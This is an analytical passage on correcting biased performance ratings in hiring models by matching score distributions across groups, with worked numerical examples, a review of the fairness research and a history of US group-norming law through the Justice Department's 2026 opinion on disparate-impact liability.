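Group norming by percentile replaces each person's score with their percentile rank within their own group. In the example company, a rating of 1 becomes the 84th percentile for a worker in group A and the 91st for a worker in group B. If the company sets one cutoff at the 90th percentile, it selects the top tenth of each group.

Standard scores are an alternative:

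standard score = (rating − group's average) / group's standard deviation

B's ratings average −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1.12, so a B worker's rating of 1 becomes 1.34, while an A worker's stays at 1. This rescaling gives the groups the same average and spread, but their distributions can still have different shapes. If one group's ratings pile up near the top of the scale, the two groups may have different shares of workers above a given cutoff. Percentiles within each group remove differences in shape too, but they discard the distances between people's ratings. They also work badly on compressed scales. If most of a group gets a 4 out of 5, those workers share one percentile, and the employer needs another rule to choose among them.

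### Quantile repair of the inputs

The same idea can be applied to a model's inputs. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, proposed a procedure that works on one input at a time:

1. Rank everyone within their own group on that input, such as a test score.
2. For each rank, find the value at that rank in every group and take the median of those values. With two groups, this is the midpoint.
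3. Give the median value to everyone at that rank.
4. Repeat for the next input, and leave the outcome labels as they were.

In an example Feldman and colleagues invented, women's test scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. After the repair, both groups average 475 with a standard deviation of 75. A man with 500 and a woman with 750 are each two standard deviations above their group's average, so both get 625. Real groups differ in size, which makes the matching coarser. They divide each group into as many ranks as the smallest group has members, so if group B has 20 workers and group A has 200, ten workers from A share each rank and get the same repaired score.

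An employer can also go only part of the way:

repaired value = (1 − λ) × original value + λ × fully matched value

With λ at 0.5, the man's 500 becomes 562.5 and the woman's 750 becomes 687.5. Stopping halfway is meant to preserve accuracy. Feldman and colleagues measured accuracy as the average of a model's success rates on the two outcomes, so guessing scores 50%. Full repair lowered accuracy from about 74% to 72% on income data and from about 72% to 50% on German credit data, where the repaired inputs had become useless for prediction. But they measured success against the original labels, and they point out that losing accuracy may be desirable if it came from past discrimination. The figures therefore don't show whether the repair made the decisions better or worse.

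### Why matching inputs one at a time may not equalise selection

If the inputs, taken together, have the same distribution in both groups, any model that uses only those inputs will give both groups the same distribution of scores, because it applies the same rule to everyone. *Classification*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, adds that a common cutoff will then select both groups at equal rates, while separate cutoffs for each group may not.

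The inputs have to match across groups when taken together, because matching each one separately can still produce different selection rates. Suppose half of each group has sales experience and half of each group has a licence. In group A, everybody has both or neither, and in group B, everybody has exactly one. Each input is matched on its own, but a rule that requires both selects half of A and nobody from B.

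A milder version can easily occur with test scores. Suppose applicants take two tests, and quantile repair has given each test an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The tests correlate at 0.8 in A and not at all in B. If the scores follow normal distributions and the employer accepts anyone whose scores add up to more than 2, it accepts 14.6% of A applicants and 7.9% of B applicants. A's totals are more spread out because people who do well on one test usually do well on the other.

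Feldman and colleagues prove that their repair makes the groups indistinguishable for a single input, but the proof does not cover several inputs repaired separately. The difficulty grows with the number of inputs because, as *Classification* shows, many features that are each barely related to group membership can together identify the group accurately. Text embeddings have many numbers per document, and matching them one by one leaves the relations between them in place. The procedure also needs ordered inputs, so Feldman and colleagues dropped unordered categories from their data. The name of a college, which carried the bias in the example company's model, is an unordered category.

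They also suggest checking the result by trying to predict each person's group from the repaired inputs. Any selection rule that accepts two groups at different rates can serve as a crude predictor of group. Suppose a rule accepts 10% of A and 8% of B, a ratio of 80%, which is the usual US rule-of-thumb threshold for adverse impact. An auditor can guess "A" for everyone the rule accepts and "B" for everyone else. The guess is right for 10% of A and 92% of B, an average of 51%. So if no predictor averages 51% or better on the repaired inputs, no rule that accepts 8% of B can accept 10% or more of A. Because 51% is barely above the 50% expected from chance, an auditor would need a large sample and a good predictor to be confident that no predictor reaches it.

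### What matching leaves inside a group

Percentiles, standard scores and quantile repair all keep the order of workers within each group. If one worker in group B has a higher rating than another, that worker still has the higher score after matching. Developers like this property because it preserves real differences in performance, but it also preserves any error that put workers in the wrong order.

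In the worked company, the average gap is half a point, so the simplest match adds 0.5 to every B worker's rating.

| B workers | True performance | Recorded rating | After adding 0.5 | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair manager | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Manager who marks B workers down | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The adjustment makes the group averages equal, but the two equally good workers in the table still have scores a full point apart. Half of the B workers had accurate ratings before the adjustment, and now none do. Matching percentiles does little better. It leaves the two workers 0.89 points apart on A's scale, and it narrows the gap only because it compresses B's wider distribution.

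The effect on selection is easiest to see if the company picks 10% of its workers for an internal programme by their ratings.

| Workers | Selected with one cutoff, unadjusted ratings | Selected after matching |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12.8% | 10.0% |
| B, fair managers | 12.8% | 17.4% |
| B, managers who mark them down | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| All of B | 7.2% | 10.0% |

More than four fifths of B's additional places go to workers who had not been underrated. The B workers who lost a point are still almost never selected, and they now lose places mainly to other B workers. Matching equalizes the selection rates, but the average true performance of those selected stays at 1.67, compared with 1.75 if every rating were accurate.

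Matching has much the same effect on the list of top performers. The company's original list omitted about 680 B workers who belonged on it. If the company matches the distributions first, B gets its full 1,587 places, but only about 146 of the 680 added workers are true top performers. The other 534 are B workers who had fair managers and performed well, but below the standard that A workers had to meet.

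### Unequal accuracy

Matching can also go wrong when every manager is fair. Suppose the groups perform equally well, but ratings correlate at 0.8 with true performance in A and at only 0.4 in B, perhaps because managers see much less of B's work. The company matches the distributions and selects the top 10% of each group. On a normal curve, the top tenth of scores averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, and the people behind those scores can be expected to perform at the correlation times that figure:

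A: 0.8 × 1.755 = 1.40

B: 0.4 × 1.755 = 0.70

The selected B workers perform half as far above average as the selected A workers. A manager who already thought B workers were weaker will feel vindicated by these results and may rate the next B workers lower. *Classification* describes a company that hires from two groups at the same rate but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other, which creates a "negative track record" for the second group. This can happen unintentionally if the company has hired mostly from the first group and knows more about how to judge it.

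Abandoning equal selection rates would also be unattractive. To get the highest expected performance from these ratings, the company would have to select about 17% of A and 3% of B, which would raise the average from 1.05 to 1.15. B workers are as good as A workers, but they would be selected less often because the company knows less about them. If managers saw B's work as clearly as A's, the company could select 10% from each group and get an average of 1.40 from both.

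### When matching gives the right answer

There are circumstances in which matching removes rating bias completely. Three conditions are sufficient:

- True performance has the same distribution in both groups.
- Within each group, the same increasing distortion applies to everyone's rating. It may take off a point, halve the differences between people or bend the scale, provided that a better worker always gets a higher rating.
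- The ratings contain equal noise in both groups.

To see why, leave the noise aside and write g for the distortion applied to group B. A worker with performance t gets the rating g(t). Because g never changes anyone's order,

share of B rated at or below g(t) = share of B performing at or below t

Each worker's rating therefore has the same percentile within their group as their performance. Performance has the same distribution in both groups, so the same percentile means the same performance. The company doesn't need to know g. For example, if every manager took a point off every B worker's rating, matching would restore it. Standard scores need a stricter version of the second condition, because they can correct a shift or a change of scale but not a nonlinear distortion. Noise doesn't spoil the result if it affects both groups' performance equally before the distortion applies, because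 workers at the same percentile then have the same amount of luck on average.

The worked company meets the first and third conditions but not the second, because only half of B's managers distort the ratings. The example with correlations of 0.8 and 0.4 fails the third. The first condition can fail even if the two groups are identical in the wider population, because it applies to the people whose scores the company matches. After the worked company dismissed everyone rated below −1, the remaining B workers performed 0.19 better than the remaining A workers but were rated 0.18 lower. Adding 0.18 to their ratings would close the gap in ratings but repair only half of the error.

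An employer can't tell from the ratings alone whether these conditions hold, so it needs evidence from the tests of managers, output and transfers before it relies on matching.

### Applicants who have no ratings

The case for matching is stronger when ratings are used only to train the model. The errors in group B's ratings vary by manager, and outside applicants have not yet had a manager at the company, so a model with access to group membership subtracts the same 0.5 from every B applicant's score. Adding 0.5 back restores the unbiased model's scores and raises the correlation with true performance from 0.45 to 0.50.

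Matching works less well if the company deletes group membership and the model uses the résumé item instead. Matching the finished scores closes the 0.18 gap between the groups, but within each group, people with the item still score 0.3 lower than equally qualified people without it. The scores' correlation with performance reaches only 0.49. The company would do better to add 0.5 to B workers' ratings before it trains the model. Some B workers' adjusted ratings would be too high and others too low, but the errors would average zero for every kind of résumé, so a model that predicts average ratings would not learn the bias.

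This works only if the résumé gives no clue to whether the manager is biased. Suppose the biased managers run all the sales teams, and résumés show who has a sales background. The model learns to take a full point off B applicants with that background and nothing off other B applicants. Adding 0.5 to every B applicant's score then leaves those with a sales background 0.5 too low and the others 0.5 too high. Before matching its training labels, an employer should therefore check whether the low ratings cluster by department, site or type of job.

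### The assumption that groups are equal

The best-known theoretical defence of matching comes from *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016). Since nobody can observe the construct directly, every method of making decisions fair depends on an assumption about it or about the observations that stand in for it. The paper names two such assumptions. "What you see is what you get" means that the observations preserve the true differences between people, apart from a small error. "We're all equal" means that the groups have nearly the same distribution on the construct.

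Friedler and colleagues make the second assumption precise using the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that one group's scores would have to move to reproduce the other group's distribution. In the example company, this distance is 0 for true performance and 0.5 for ratings. They then prove that if the groups are nearly equal on the construct, a procedure that gives them nearly equal distributions of decisions is non-discriminatory.

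They also show why the assumption is necessary. When two groups really differ in performance and a biased measurement exaggerates the difference, matching treats the groups as equal, so members of the stronger group get worse decisions than less skilled members of the other. Using the measurements uncorrected is unfair to the weaker group because it overstates the real difference. Neither procedure is right in every case, and Friedler and colleagues conclude that the choice has to follow from an explicit belief about which case applies.

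Their guarantee is narrower than the word "non-discriminatory" suggests. They define it through a ratio that they call group skew:

group skew = distortion between groups / average distortion within groups

A decision process passes if the ratio is small. Errors that scramble people within a group increase the denominator, which makes the ratio smaller. A company could hand out scores arbitrarily and pass, as long as each group received the same mix. Once the group averages match, the measure therefore doesn't detect the B workers whose managers marked them down a point. Friedler and colleagues define fairness to individuals separately, as similar people getting similar decisions, and state that no procedure can guarantee it if the measurement is biased.

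"We're all equal" can also be read as a moral position. The groups may differ in performance today, but the decision-maker chooses to treat them as equal because the difference comes from circumstances outside people's control, such as the quality of their schools. Friedler and colleagues take this idea from the economist John Roemer and observe that the mathematics is the same under both readings. An employer needs different evidence for each, however. Tests of the ratings could refute the factual reading but not the moral one. The director who wanted equal hiring rates whether or not the reviews were accurate already held the moral reading. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) builds on this reading and argues that the fairness of an outcome depends on how much it is worth to the people affected and what moral claim they have to it, as well as on the cause of the inequality.

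Someone who accepts the moral reading still has a reason to look at differences within each group. If the purpose is to stop people from losing opportunities because of circumstances they didn't choose, those circumstances include the manager their company assigned them to.

### Constraints that recover the best model

A more practical argument is that forcing a model to treat groups alike can make it more accurate. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) describes a case where this happens. The best possible rule accepts the same share of groups A and B and has the same error rate η in both. The records for A are correct, but in B a share ν of the good candidates, chosen at random, are mislabelled as bad. A developer then looks for the rule that makes the fewest errors on these records.

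Suppose that η is 20% and ν is 50%, and consider 100 people from each group whom the best rule would accept.

| Group | Recorded as good | Errors if accepted | Errors if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 40 |

Eighty of the 100 B candidates are good, but the records show only 40. According to those records, rejecting all 100 produces 20 fewer errors than accepting them all, so an unconstrained developer ends up with a rule that rejects everyone in B.

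Adding a requirement of equal opportunity, also called true positive rate parity, means the rule must accept the same share of recorded good candidates from each group. A rule that rejects all of B would then also have to reject all of A, which adds 60 errors and avoids only 20. With this requirement, the rule with the fewest recorded errors is the one that is actually best. Blum and Stangl prove that this holds under fairly broad conditions, including some in which good B candidates are missing from the data. If B makes up no more than a third of the population and η is below 25%, the method works however many good B candidates have been mislabelled or lost, as long as some remain. The proof assumes unlimited data.

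Equal opportunity differs from distribution matching, though. The constraint closest to matching is demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, and Blum and Stangl report that it fails. In their example, half of the candidates in each group are good, but half of group B's good candidates are missing from the data, so good candidates make up only a third of the B records. The best rule accepts half of group A but only a third of the remaining B candidates. This violates demographic parity, so the developer has to choose a worse rule to comply. An employer whose unfair ratings have driven good B workers away would be in this position.

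For mislabelling, Blum and Stangl only assert that demographic parity has similar limitations, and their own model seems to give the opposite result. Mislabelling changes nobody's inputs, so the best rule still accepts equal shares of both groups and satisfies demographic parity. In the example above, a rule that rejected all of B would again have to reject all of A, by the same arithmetic as for equal opportunity. This result also agrees with Liao and Naghizadeh's findings for the two criteria. Matching therefore has a sounder basis than Blum and Stangl allow if managers mislabel people, and a weaker one if people have left.

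The theory depends on much the same conditions as before. Equal shares of good candidates correspond to equal true distributions, equal error rates to equal noise, and random relabelling to a distortion shared by the whole group. The company in the worked example meets the last condition only approximately, because its biased managers mainly remove borderline top performers from the list. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the recovery result to arbitrary data distributions and classes of model, but still requires the most accurate rule to be fair on the true data and robust, and the bias to stay within certain limits.

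Blum and Stangl also examine repairing the data itself by giving B's good examples more weight until both groups have the same proportion of good examples. This works if the only problem is mislabelling, but it can fail completely when there are two kinds of bias at once. For example, B might have 800 people, of whom 200 are good, the same proportion as in A. Two thirds of the 600 others never enter the data, and half of the good ones receive a bad label. The data then contains 100 people recorded as good and 300 recorded as bad, including 100 who are really good. The recorded proportion of good examples is a quarter, as in A, so a developer who compares the proportions finds nothing to adjust, although half of the good B candidates have the wrong label.

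### A check against an audit experiment

In theory, equal proportions can hide bias, but employers rarely have the data to tell whether they do. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2025) examines this question with real hiring decisions, using an earlier field experiment in which researchers sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 job openings in retail sales, administration, cleaning and security in 11 US cities. The applicants were about 30, 50 or 65 years old and had comparable skills and experience, so callback rates would have been equal if employers had ignored age. Compared with the youngest group, the middle group was 18% less likely to get a callback and the oldest 35% less likely.

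Sariola and colleagues merged the two older groups and trained models to predict callbacks. In their data, 19% of 13,401 younger applicants and 14% of 25,532 older applicants had received one. The inputs included the applicant's age group, gender, city, education and skills. In testing, each model "called back" the 16% of applicants with the highest scores. The researchers compared three ways of preparing the data:

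- They left it unchanged.
- They equalised the base rates by deleting older applicants without a callback, at random, until both groups had the same callback rate. (In the full data, this takes about 6,300 deletions.)
- They changed labels. A model estimated how much being younger raised each applicant's chance of a callback. The researchers then took callbacks away from younger applicants who seemed to owe them to their age and gave callbacks to the same number of older applicants, until the rates were equal.

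The main measure was the false positive rate among younger applicants minus the rate among older ones. A false positive here is an applicant the model selects despite a "no callback" label, so a positive difference means that the model selects a larger share of the younger applicants with that label than of the older ones.

With unchanged data, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) had a gap of 0.038 that disfavored older applicants. The other random forest results follow.

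| Training data | Labels used for testing | Gap | Gap with discrimination doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates equalised | Original | −0.031 | −0.038 |
| Base rates equalised | Changed | 0.042 | 0.133 |
| Labels changed | Changed | 0.017 | 0.049 |

The first two rows describe the same model. It appears to favour older applicants slightly when tested on the employers' own decisions, but when tested on the changed labels it favours younger applicants about as much as the model trained on raw data did. For a neural network, the gap on the changed labels after equalising base rates was 0.095, which is the disparity of roughly 10% in the study's summary. When the researchers doubled the discrimination by removing older applicants who had received callbacks until the callback rates were 10 percentage points apart, the gaps measured on the two sets of labels also moved further apart.

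The researchers also resampled the résumés to make the data more like an ordinary applicant pool, in which a useful skill is more common in one group. Employers preferred Spanish speakers, so in the resampled data 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones spoke Spanish. The neural network trained on equalised base rates then had a gap of −0.11 on the original labels and 0.27 on the changed ones.

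The mechanism is plausible because deleting rejected older applicants at random changes the proportions but leaves every remaining label as it was. The data still include older applicants whom employers rejected because of their age as examples of people to reject, and younger applicants who benefited from their age as examples of people to call back. The test on the original labels is also untrustworthy. As in the example company, when records mislabel a group's good members as bad, they inflate a fair model's false positive rate for that group.

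How much disparity really remained is less certain, because the changed labels are estimates. Nobody knows how good the invented applicants were, as Sariola and colleagues acknowledge. The model in the last row was trained and tested on labels from the same procedure, so its low gap partly reflects the consistency of those labels. The procedure is meant to correct the decisions in which age mattered most, but the published algorithm gives callbacks to the older applicants with the smallest estimated age effect, when it should choose those with the largest. This may be an error in the write-up. If the researchers ran the algorithm as published, the changed labels are not the ones the study describes, and the gaps in the last two rows would need recalculating.

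The models also predicted callbacks poorly. Given a random pair of applicants, one with a callback and one without, a random forest trained on unchanged data ranked the one with the callback higher only 57.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study covers one intervention, one form of discrimination and decisions about strangers' résumés, and did not test percentile matching or employee ratings. Its firmest result is that a company that equalises its base rates and tests the model on its own biased records can be wrong even about which group the remaining disparity favours.

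### Matching while the evaluation process is still biased

An employer that discovers its ratings are biased may have to keep hiring before it can get better ones. Reviews happen once a year, new forms and training take time to have an effect, and a model needs enough corrected ratings to learn from. In the meantime, the employer's only realistic options may be to match score distributions across groups or to use scores it knows are biased.

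In the worked example, matching is clearly better than repairing the measurement for outside applicants. If the model has access to group membership, adding 0.5 to B's scores equalizes the hiring rates and improves the quality of the people hired. The employer doesn't have to identify the biased managers or gather the evidence needed to correct their ratings individually. It only has to be reasonably sure that the groups perform equally well and that the distortion is spread evenly over the applicants. A pattern that an AI drafting tool repeats in every B worker's review would fit these conditions quite well, but harsh ratings from three managers in one department would not.

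Partial repair lets a company close only the part of the rating gap that the evidence attributes to bias. If blind tests suggest that bias accounts for about half of the gap, the company can set λ to 0.5 to close half of it. This is more defensible than a full match, which treats the whole gap as error, but it still applies the correction to people who were rated fairly as well as those who weren't.

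Matching has a drawback that grows with time. Feldman and colleagues describe their method as "masking bias", and an employer that looks only at matched scores loses the clearest sign that something is wrong with its ratings. Matching sets the gap between groups to zero whether the managers have improved or become worse. A company that uses matching as a stopgap should therefore keep the original ratings alongside the adjusted ones, record which manager gave each rating, and continue to test the originals.

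## Group norming in US employment testing and the law

In the 1980s, public employment offices in the United States used group norming to decide which job seekers to send to employers. A scientific committee defended the practice in 1989, and Congress banned it in 1991. The offices adjusted test scores, not supervisors' ratings, but the ban still restricts what an employer can do about biased ratings.

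### The General Aptitude Test Battery

The US Employment Service developed the General Aptitude Test Battery in the 1940s to measure abilities such as verbal reasoning, arithmetic and manual dexterity. In the early 1980s the psychologist John Hunter analysed more than 500 studies of the battery and concluded that it predicted performance in almost every kind of job. An employment office could therefore test all its applicants and refer the top scorers to whichever employer was hiring, without studying each job separately.

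Black applicants scored about one standard deviation lower than white applicants on average, so few of them would have ranked near the top. The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* explains that the system therefore converted raw scores into percentiles within three groups: Black applicants, Hispanic applicants and everyone else.

The federal government introduced group norming in 1981 with little publicity, and employment services in 38 states came to use it. In 1986 the head of the Justice Department's civil rights division objected that it discriminated illegally against white applicants. The Labor Department then asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on scientific questions, to review the system.

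### The argument about wrongly rejected workers

The council's committee published its report, *Fairness in Employment Testing*, edited by John Hartigan and Alexandra Wigdor, in 1989. It found that the battery predicted performance only modestly, with a correlation of about 0.3 after statistical correction. A test this imprecise turns away many people who would have done the job well, and the committee argued that these mistakes affect minority applicants more.

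The reason is that the groups differed much more on the test than they could be expected to differ at work. If a test correlates at 0.3 with performance, and people with the same score perform equally well whatever their group, then

expected gap in performance = 0.3 × gap in test scores

A gap of one standard deviation on the test therefore predicts a gap of only 0.3 standard deviations in performance. The table shows an invented case with these figures and normal distributions. The office refers the top fifth of majority applicants, and "able" describes anyone who would perform better than the average majority worker.

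| | Majority | Minority, same cutoff | Minority, within-group percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants referred | 20% | 3.3% | 20% |
| Able applicants referred | 27% | 6% | 29% |
| Referred applicants who are able | 67% | 65% | 55% |

With a single cutoff, an able majority applicant is almost five times as likely to get a referral as an able minority applicant. Within-group percentiles give them nearly equal chances, but 55% of the referred minority applicants are then able, compared with 67% of the referred majority applicants.

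The committee gave more weight to the able people the test would miss. It recommended continuing to adjust scores so that able applicants had roughly equal chances of referral regardless of their group. It also wanted employers to see a second score showing how likely each applicant was to perform above average. Someone who thinks that applicants with equal expected performance should have equal chances would prefer the single cutoff. No pair of cutoffs in this example satisfies both principles, so the choice between them is partly moral.

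The committee's statistics apply to any low-scoring group, whatever its race. An able white applicant who does badly on tests is also likely to be rejected, and within-group scoring does not help that person. Critics of the committee considered this a serious weakness. Similarly, in the worked example, matching closed the gap between groups but left the B workers with harsh managers at a disadvantage.

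### Supervisors' ratings as the criterion

Most studies of the battery used supervisors' ratings as the criterion, so in practice an "able" worker was one whose supervisor gave a good rating. The committee had to decide how much noise those ratings contained, because noise in the criterion makes a test look less valid than it is. The usual correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the ratings)

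Hunter had assumed a reliability of 0.60, and the committee assumed 0.80. An observed correlation of 0.20 becomes 0.26 under Hunter's assumption and 0.22 under the committee's. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt later found a figure of 0.52 for agreement between supervisors, which would raise the correlation to 0.28. The committee may therefore have underestimated the test's validity and somewhat overstated the case for adjusting scores. Even with a correlation of 0.28, though, many able people would still score below the cutoff.

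Bias in the ratings is a harder problem. The National Academies' *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction* quotes an earlier council report's warning that a test may unfairly exclude members of a low-scoring group if the gap in scores doesn't reflect a real difference in job performance. The committee checked for this by testing whether one equation predicted Black and white workers' performance equally well, and found that the equation was more likely to overestimate Black workers' ratings than to underestimate them.

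Researchers usually take such a result as evidence that a test isn't biased against Black applicants, but that conclusion depends on the ratings being accurate. If supervisors took 0.1 off Black workers' ratings, a test that predicted true performance accurately on average would appear to overestimate those workers by 0.1. The committee cautioned that the ratings might be biased, but it had no independent record of performance to correct them with.

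The episode is therefore weak evidence about norming as a remedy for biased ratings. The employment offices normed the test scores and left the performance ratings unchanged. The committee defended them because the test was imprecise, and did not find that it understated minority workers' performance. Its argument still adds to the case for matching, because an imprecise score can exclude many competent members of a low-scoring group even when nobody is biased, and matching helps some of them.

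### What Congress banned

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 ended within-group scoring, with bipartisan support and almost no opposition. It amended Title VII, the part of the 1964 Civil Rights Act that prohibits employment discrimination. When selecting or referring people for jobs or promotions, employers and employment agencies may not "adjust the scores of, use different cutoff scores for," or "otherwise alter the results of, employment related tests" on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

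The ban protects majority and minority applicants alike. Its wording makes no exception for an adjustment that would make the scores more accurate. In the worked company, the best use of matching was to add 0.5 to every B applicant's score, which raised the correlation with true performance. If A and B are racial groups, or men and women, that is also the use the statute most clearly forbids, provided that a model's score counts as the result of a test. The statute does not define "employment related tests", but a score that ranks applicants for a job is a natural candidate. (Age and disability are not on the list, although other laws cover them.)

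Employers can also make the adjustment earlier, and courts have not settled how far the ban applies in those cases. The table shows how well the ban's wording fits each case.

| What the employer changes by group | How the wording applies |
|---|---|
| Applicants' final scores, or the cutoff | Directly, if the model is a test |
| Applicants' test results, before they enter a model | Almost as directly, since these are results of tests |
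| Past ratings of candidates for promotion | Only if a manager's rating counts as a test |
| Current employees' ratings, used only as training labels | Doubtful, since no applicant's result changes |

The last case matters most for biased ratings. Suppose the company adds 0.5 to B employees' ratings, trains a model on the adjusted ratings without group membership as an input, and scores every applicant by the same rule. A defender could argue that the company has built a different test and applied it equally to everyone, while a critic could argue that it has still altered results by group, only one step earlier. The defence is harder to make if the same ratings also decide promotions, because the employees are then candidates themselves.

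An older case about a written exam gives the defender some support. In *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), a police department gave applicants a 25-part exam and then scored only nine parts, chosen partly because they reduced the disadvantage to Black applicants. A federal appeals court held that this was not the practice Congress had banned, because the department scored everyone on the same nine parts. However, the department only chose which parts to score and did not change anyone's answers. Adding points to the ratings of employees from one group is closer to what the employment offices did.

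Even if the 1991 wording doesn't apply, Title VII's general ban on treating people differently by race or sex could. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. Under the ruling, an employer that discards results for this reason needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for discrimination, and a gap in results alone is not enough.

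The law gives employers a reason, beyond the statistical one, to find out where a rating gap comes from. A company that checks each disputed rating against records of the work can correct the wrong ones regardless of the employee's group. Adding the same number of points to every rating in one group is much harder to defend, even if the adjustment is right on average.

### Vague rankings at Albemarle

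The law on the ratings themselves begins with a case about a paper mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina. The Albemarle Paper Company had kept Black workers out of its better jobs, and it required applicants for skilled work to pass tests of general ability. Shortly before a trial over these tests, the company hired a psychologist to show that the tests were related to the work. Supervisors compared their workers two at a time and picked the one who did the better job. The psychologist then checked whether the workers who ranked higher also had higher test scores.

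In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court found this study inadequate. Nobody could tell what criteria the supervisors had used to choose the better worker, or whether they had all used the same ones. The Court doubted that they had applied "a focused and stable body of criteria of any kind". Having two supervisors rank each worker did not solve this, since two people can agree without either having a clear standard.

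The study had other defects besides the rankings. In four groups of jobs, only one of two supposedly interchangeable versions of a test correlated with the rankings. The study also covered mostly experienced white workers in higher-level jobs, while many of the applicants were young, inexperienced and not white. The decision therefore doesn't establish that vague rankings alone would invalidate a study.

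It also does not prohibit supervisors' ratings as a criterion. An employer that relies on them in court must be able to explain what the supervisors were judging. The company in the worked example could probably meet that requirement with a good form and clear instructions, but half of its B workers would still lose a point. Catching that requires looking for bias as well as vagueness, and the Court quoted federal guidance of the time that recommended doing so.

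### The 1978 Uniform Guidelines

Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, expanded this guidance in 1978. eCFR's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (1978) covers selection rates first, then the quality of the evidence behind a test.

The best-known part is the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies use to decide whether to examine a selection procedure further. They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. When the company in the worked example selected 10% of its workers by unadjusted ratings, it picked 12.8% of group A and 7.2% of group B, a ratio of 56%. The hiring model that used group membership selected 17.4% of A applicants and 2.6% of B applicants, a ratio of 15%.

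The rule is a rough guide. Smaller differences can count as adverse impact if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not when only a few people applied. Neither the ratio nor the gap in average ratings can show whether the ratings are biased.

Under the Guidelines, a procedure with adverse impact is discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. One way to validate it is to correlate scores with job performance. Because subjective evaluations can be biased, the Guidelines instruct employers to develop rating methods and instructions carefully and to examine all criterion measures for "freedom from factors which would unfairly alter scores of members of any group". This examination is most important, according to the Guidelines, when the groups' measured performance differs significantly, as it does for the company in the worked example.

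Another instruction is to keep selection scores out of the judgements of employees that are later used as the criterion, which guards against managers deferring to a model's scores.

The Guidelines, however, don't require a validity study where a procedure has no adverse impact. Under them, an employer that matches score distributions and selects equal shares of each group therefore never has to examine its ratings. In the worked company, matching brings the ratio of selection rates to 100%, but the managers who mark B workers down continue to do so. The 1991 ban makes some forms of matching illegal, but the four-fifths rule gives employers an incentive to equalise selection rates by any remaining legal means.

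### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

That incentive is central to the current dispute over the Guidelines. Since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court has held that an employer can violate Title VII without intending to discriminate. Under this rule, known as disparate-impact liability, an employer whose practice disproportionately excludes one group must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Congress wrote the rule into the statute in 1991, in the same act that banned score adjustment.

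On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC had been applying the rule unconstitutionally. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the office observes that nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so an employer that fears a lawsuit over unequal results has a reason to make decisions by race to even them out. New Haven did this when it discarded the firefighters' exam, and the office argues that the government may not push employers into it.

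The office's solution is to read the statute narrowly. An employer would be liable only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The opinion sets three conditions:

- Courts should presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are job-related, and the employer need only show that they reasonably serve a valid purpose.
- The person suing must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity.
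- That person must also identify an alternative that works equally well and has less disparate impact.

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the Guidelines demand far too much. It counts 34 "essential" items that an employer must document when it validates a test against job performance, and says the expense discourages employers from trying new methods. The complaint about paperwork is reasonable, but one of the items it cites is a full description of the performance measures and of how the employer observed, recorded and quantified them. Without that description, an outsider can hardly judge whether the ratings are biased. The Office treats it as a burden and doesn't discuss how else anyone would discover that a performance measure was faulty.

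Six months earlier, the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology had argued against abandoning the Guidelines. SIOP (2025) warned that without a common framework, "merit" could mean whatever individual managers think it means, which is a fair description of what went wrong at Albemarle. The society also cites research finding that well-designed and validated selection procedures can raise productivity by 20% to 50%. Its members are paid to do such validation. Much research on selection also measures performance by supervisors' ratings, so some of the uncertainty about ratings applies to this figure too.

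The opinion could also affect employers who try to match distributions indirectly. It treats even a step that is neutral on its face as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Under that theory, reweighting or relabelling training data to equalise hiring rates would be illegal even if the finished model scored everyone by the same rule. An employer that changed its ratings because it had evidence they were inaccurate would have a stronger defence, since its purpose would be accuracy.

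### What the opinion binds, and what remains in force

Executive agencies customarily follow the Office of Legal Counsel's interpretations, and the Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for federal hiring, acted quickly. In July 2026 it removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations but kept its requirements that employment practices be job-related, professionally developed and based on a sound analysis of the job.

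Courts are free to disagree with the opinion. Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* describes it as not binding, though with real implications for private employers. The opinion can't amend Title VII or overrule *Albemarle*, and job applicants and state agencies can still sue. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders called the opinion a risk to employers. An employer that relied on it and stopped validating its tests could lack the evidence it needs if sued. The opinion also doesn't address disparate-impact claims about age, which come under a different statute.

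The EEOC plans to withdraw the Guidelines themselves. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027 (National Law Review, *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda*, 2026). In October the agency sent the rescission to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). As of early December 2026 there were no news reports that it had issued the final rule, so employers should treat the Guidelines as still in force.

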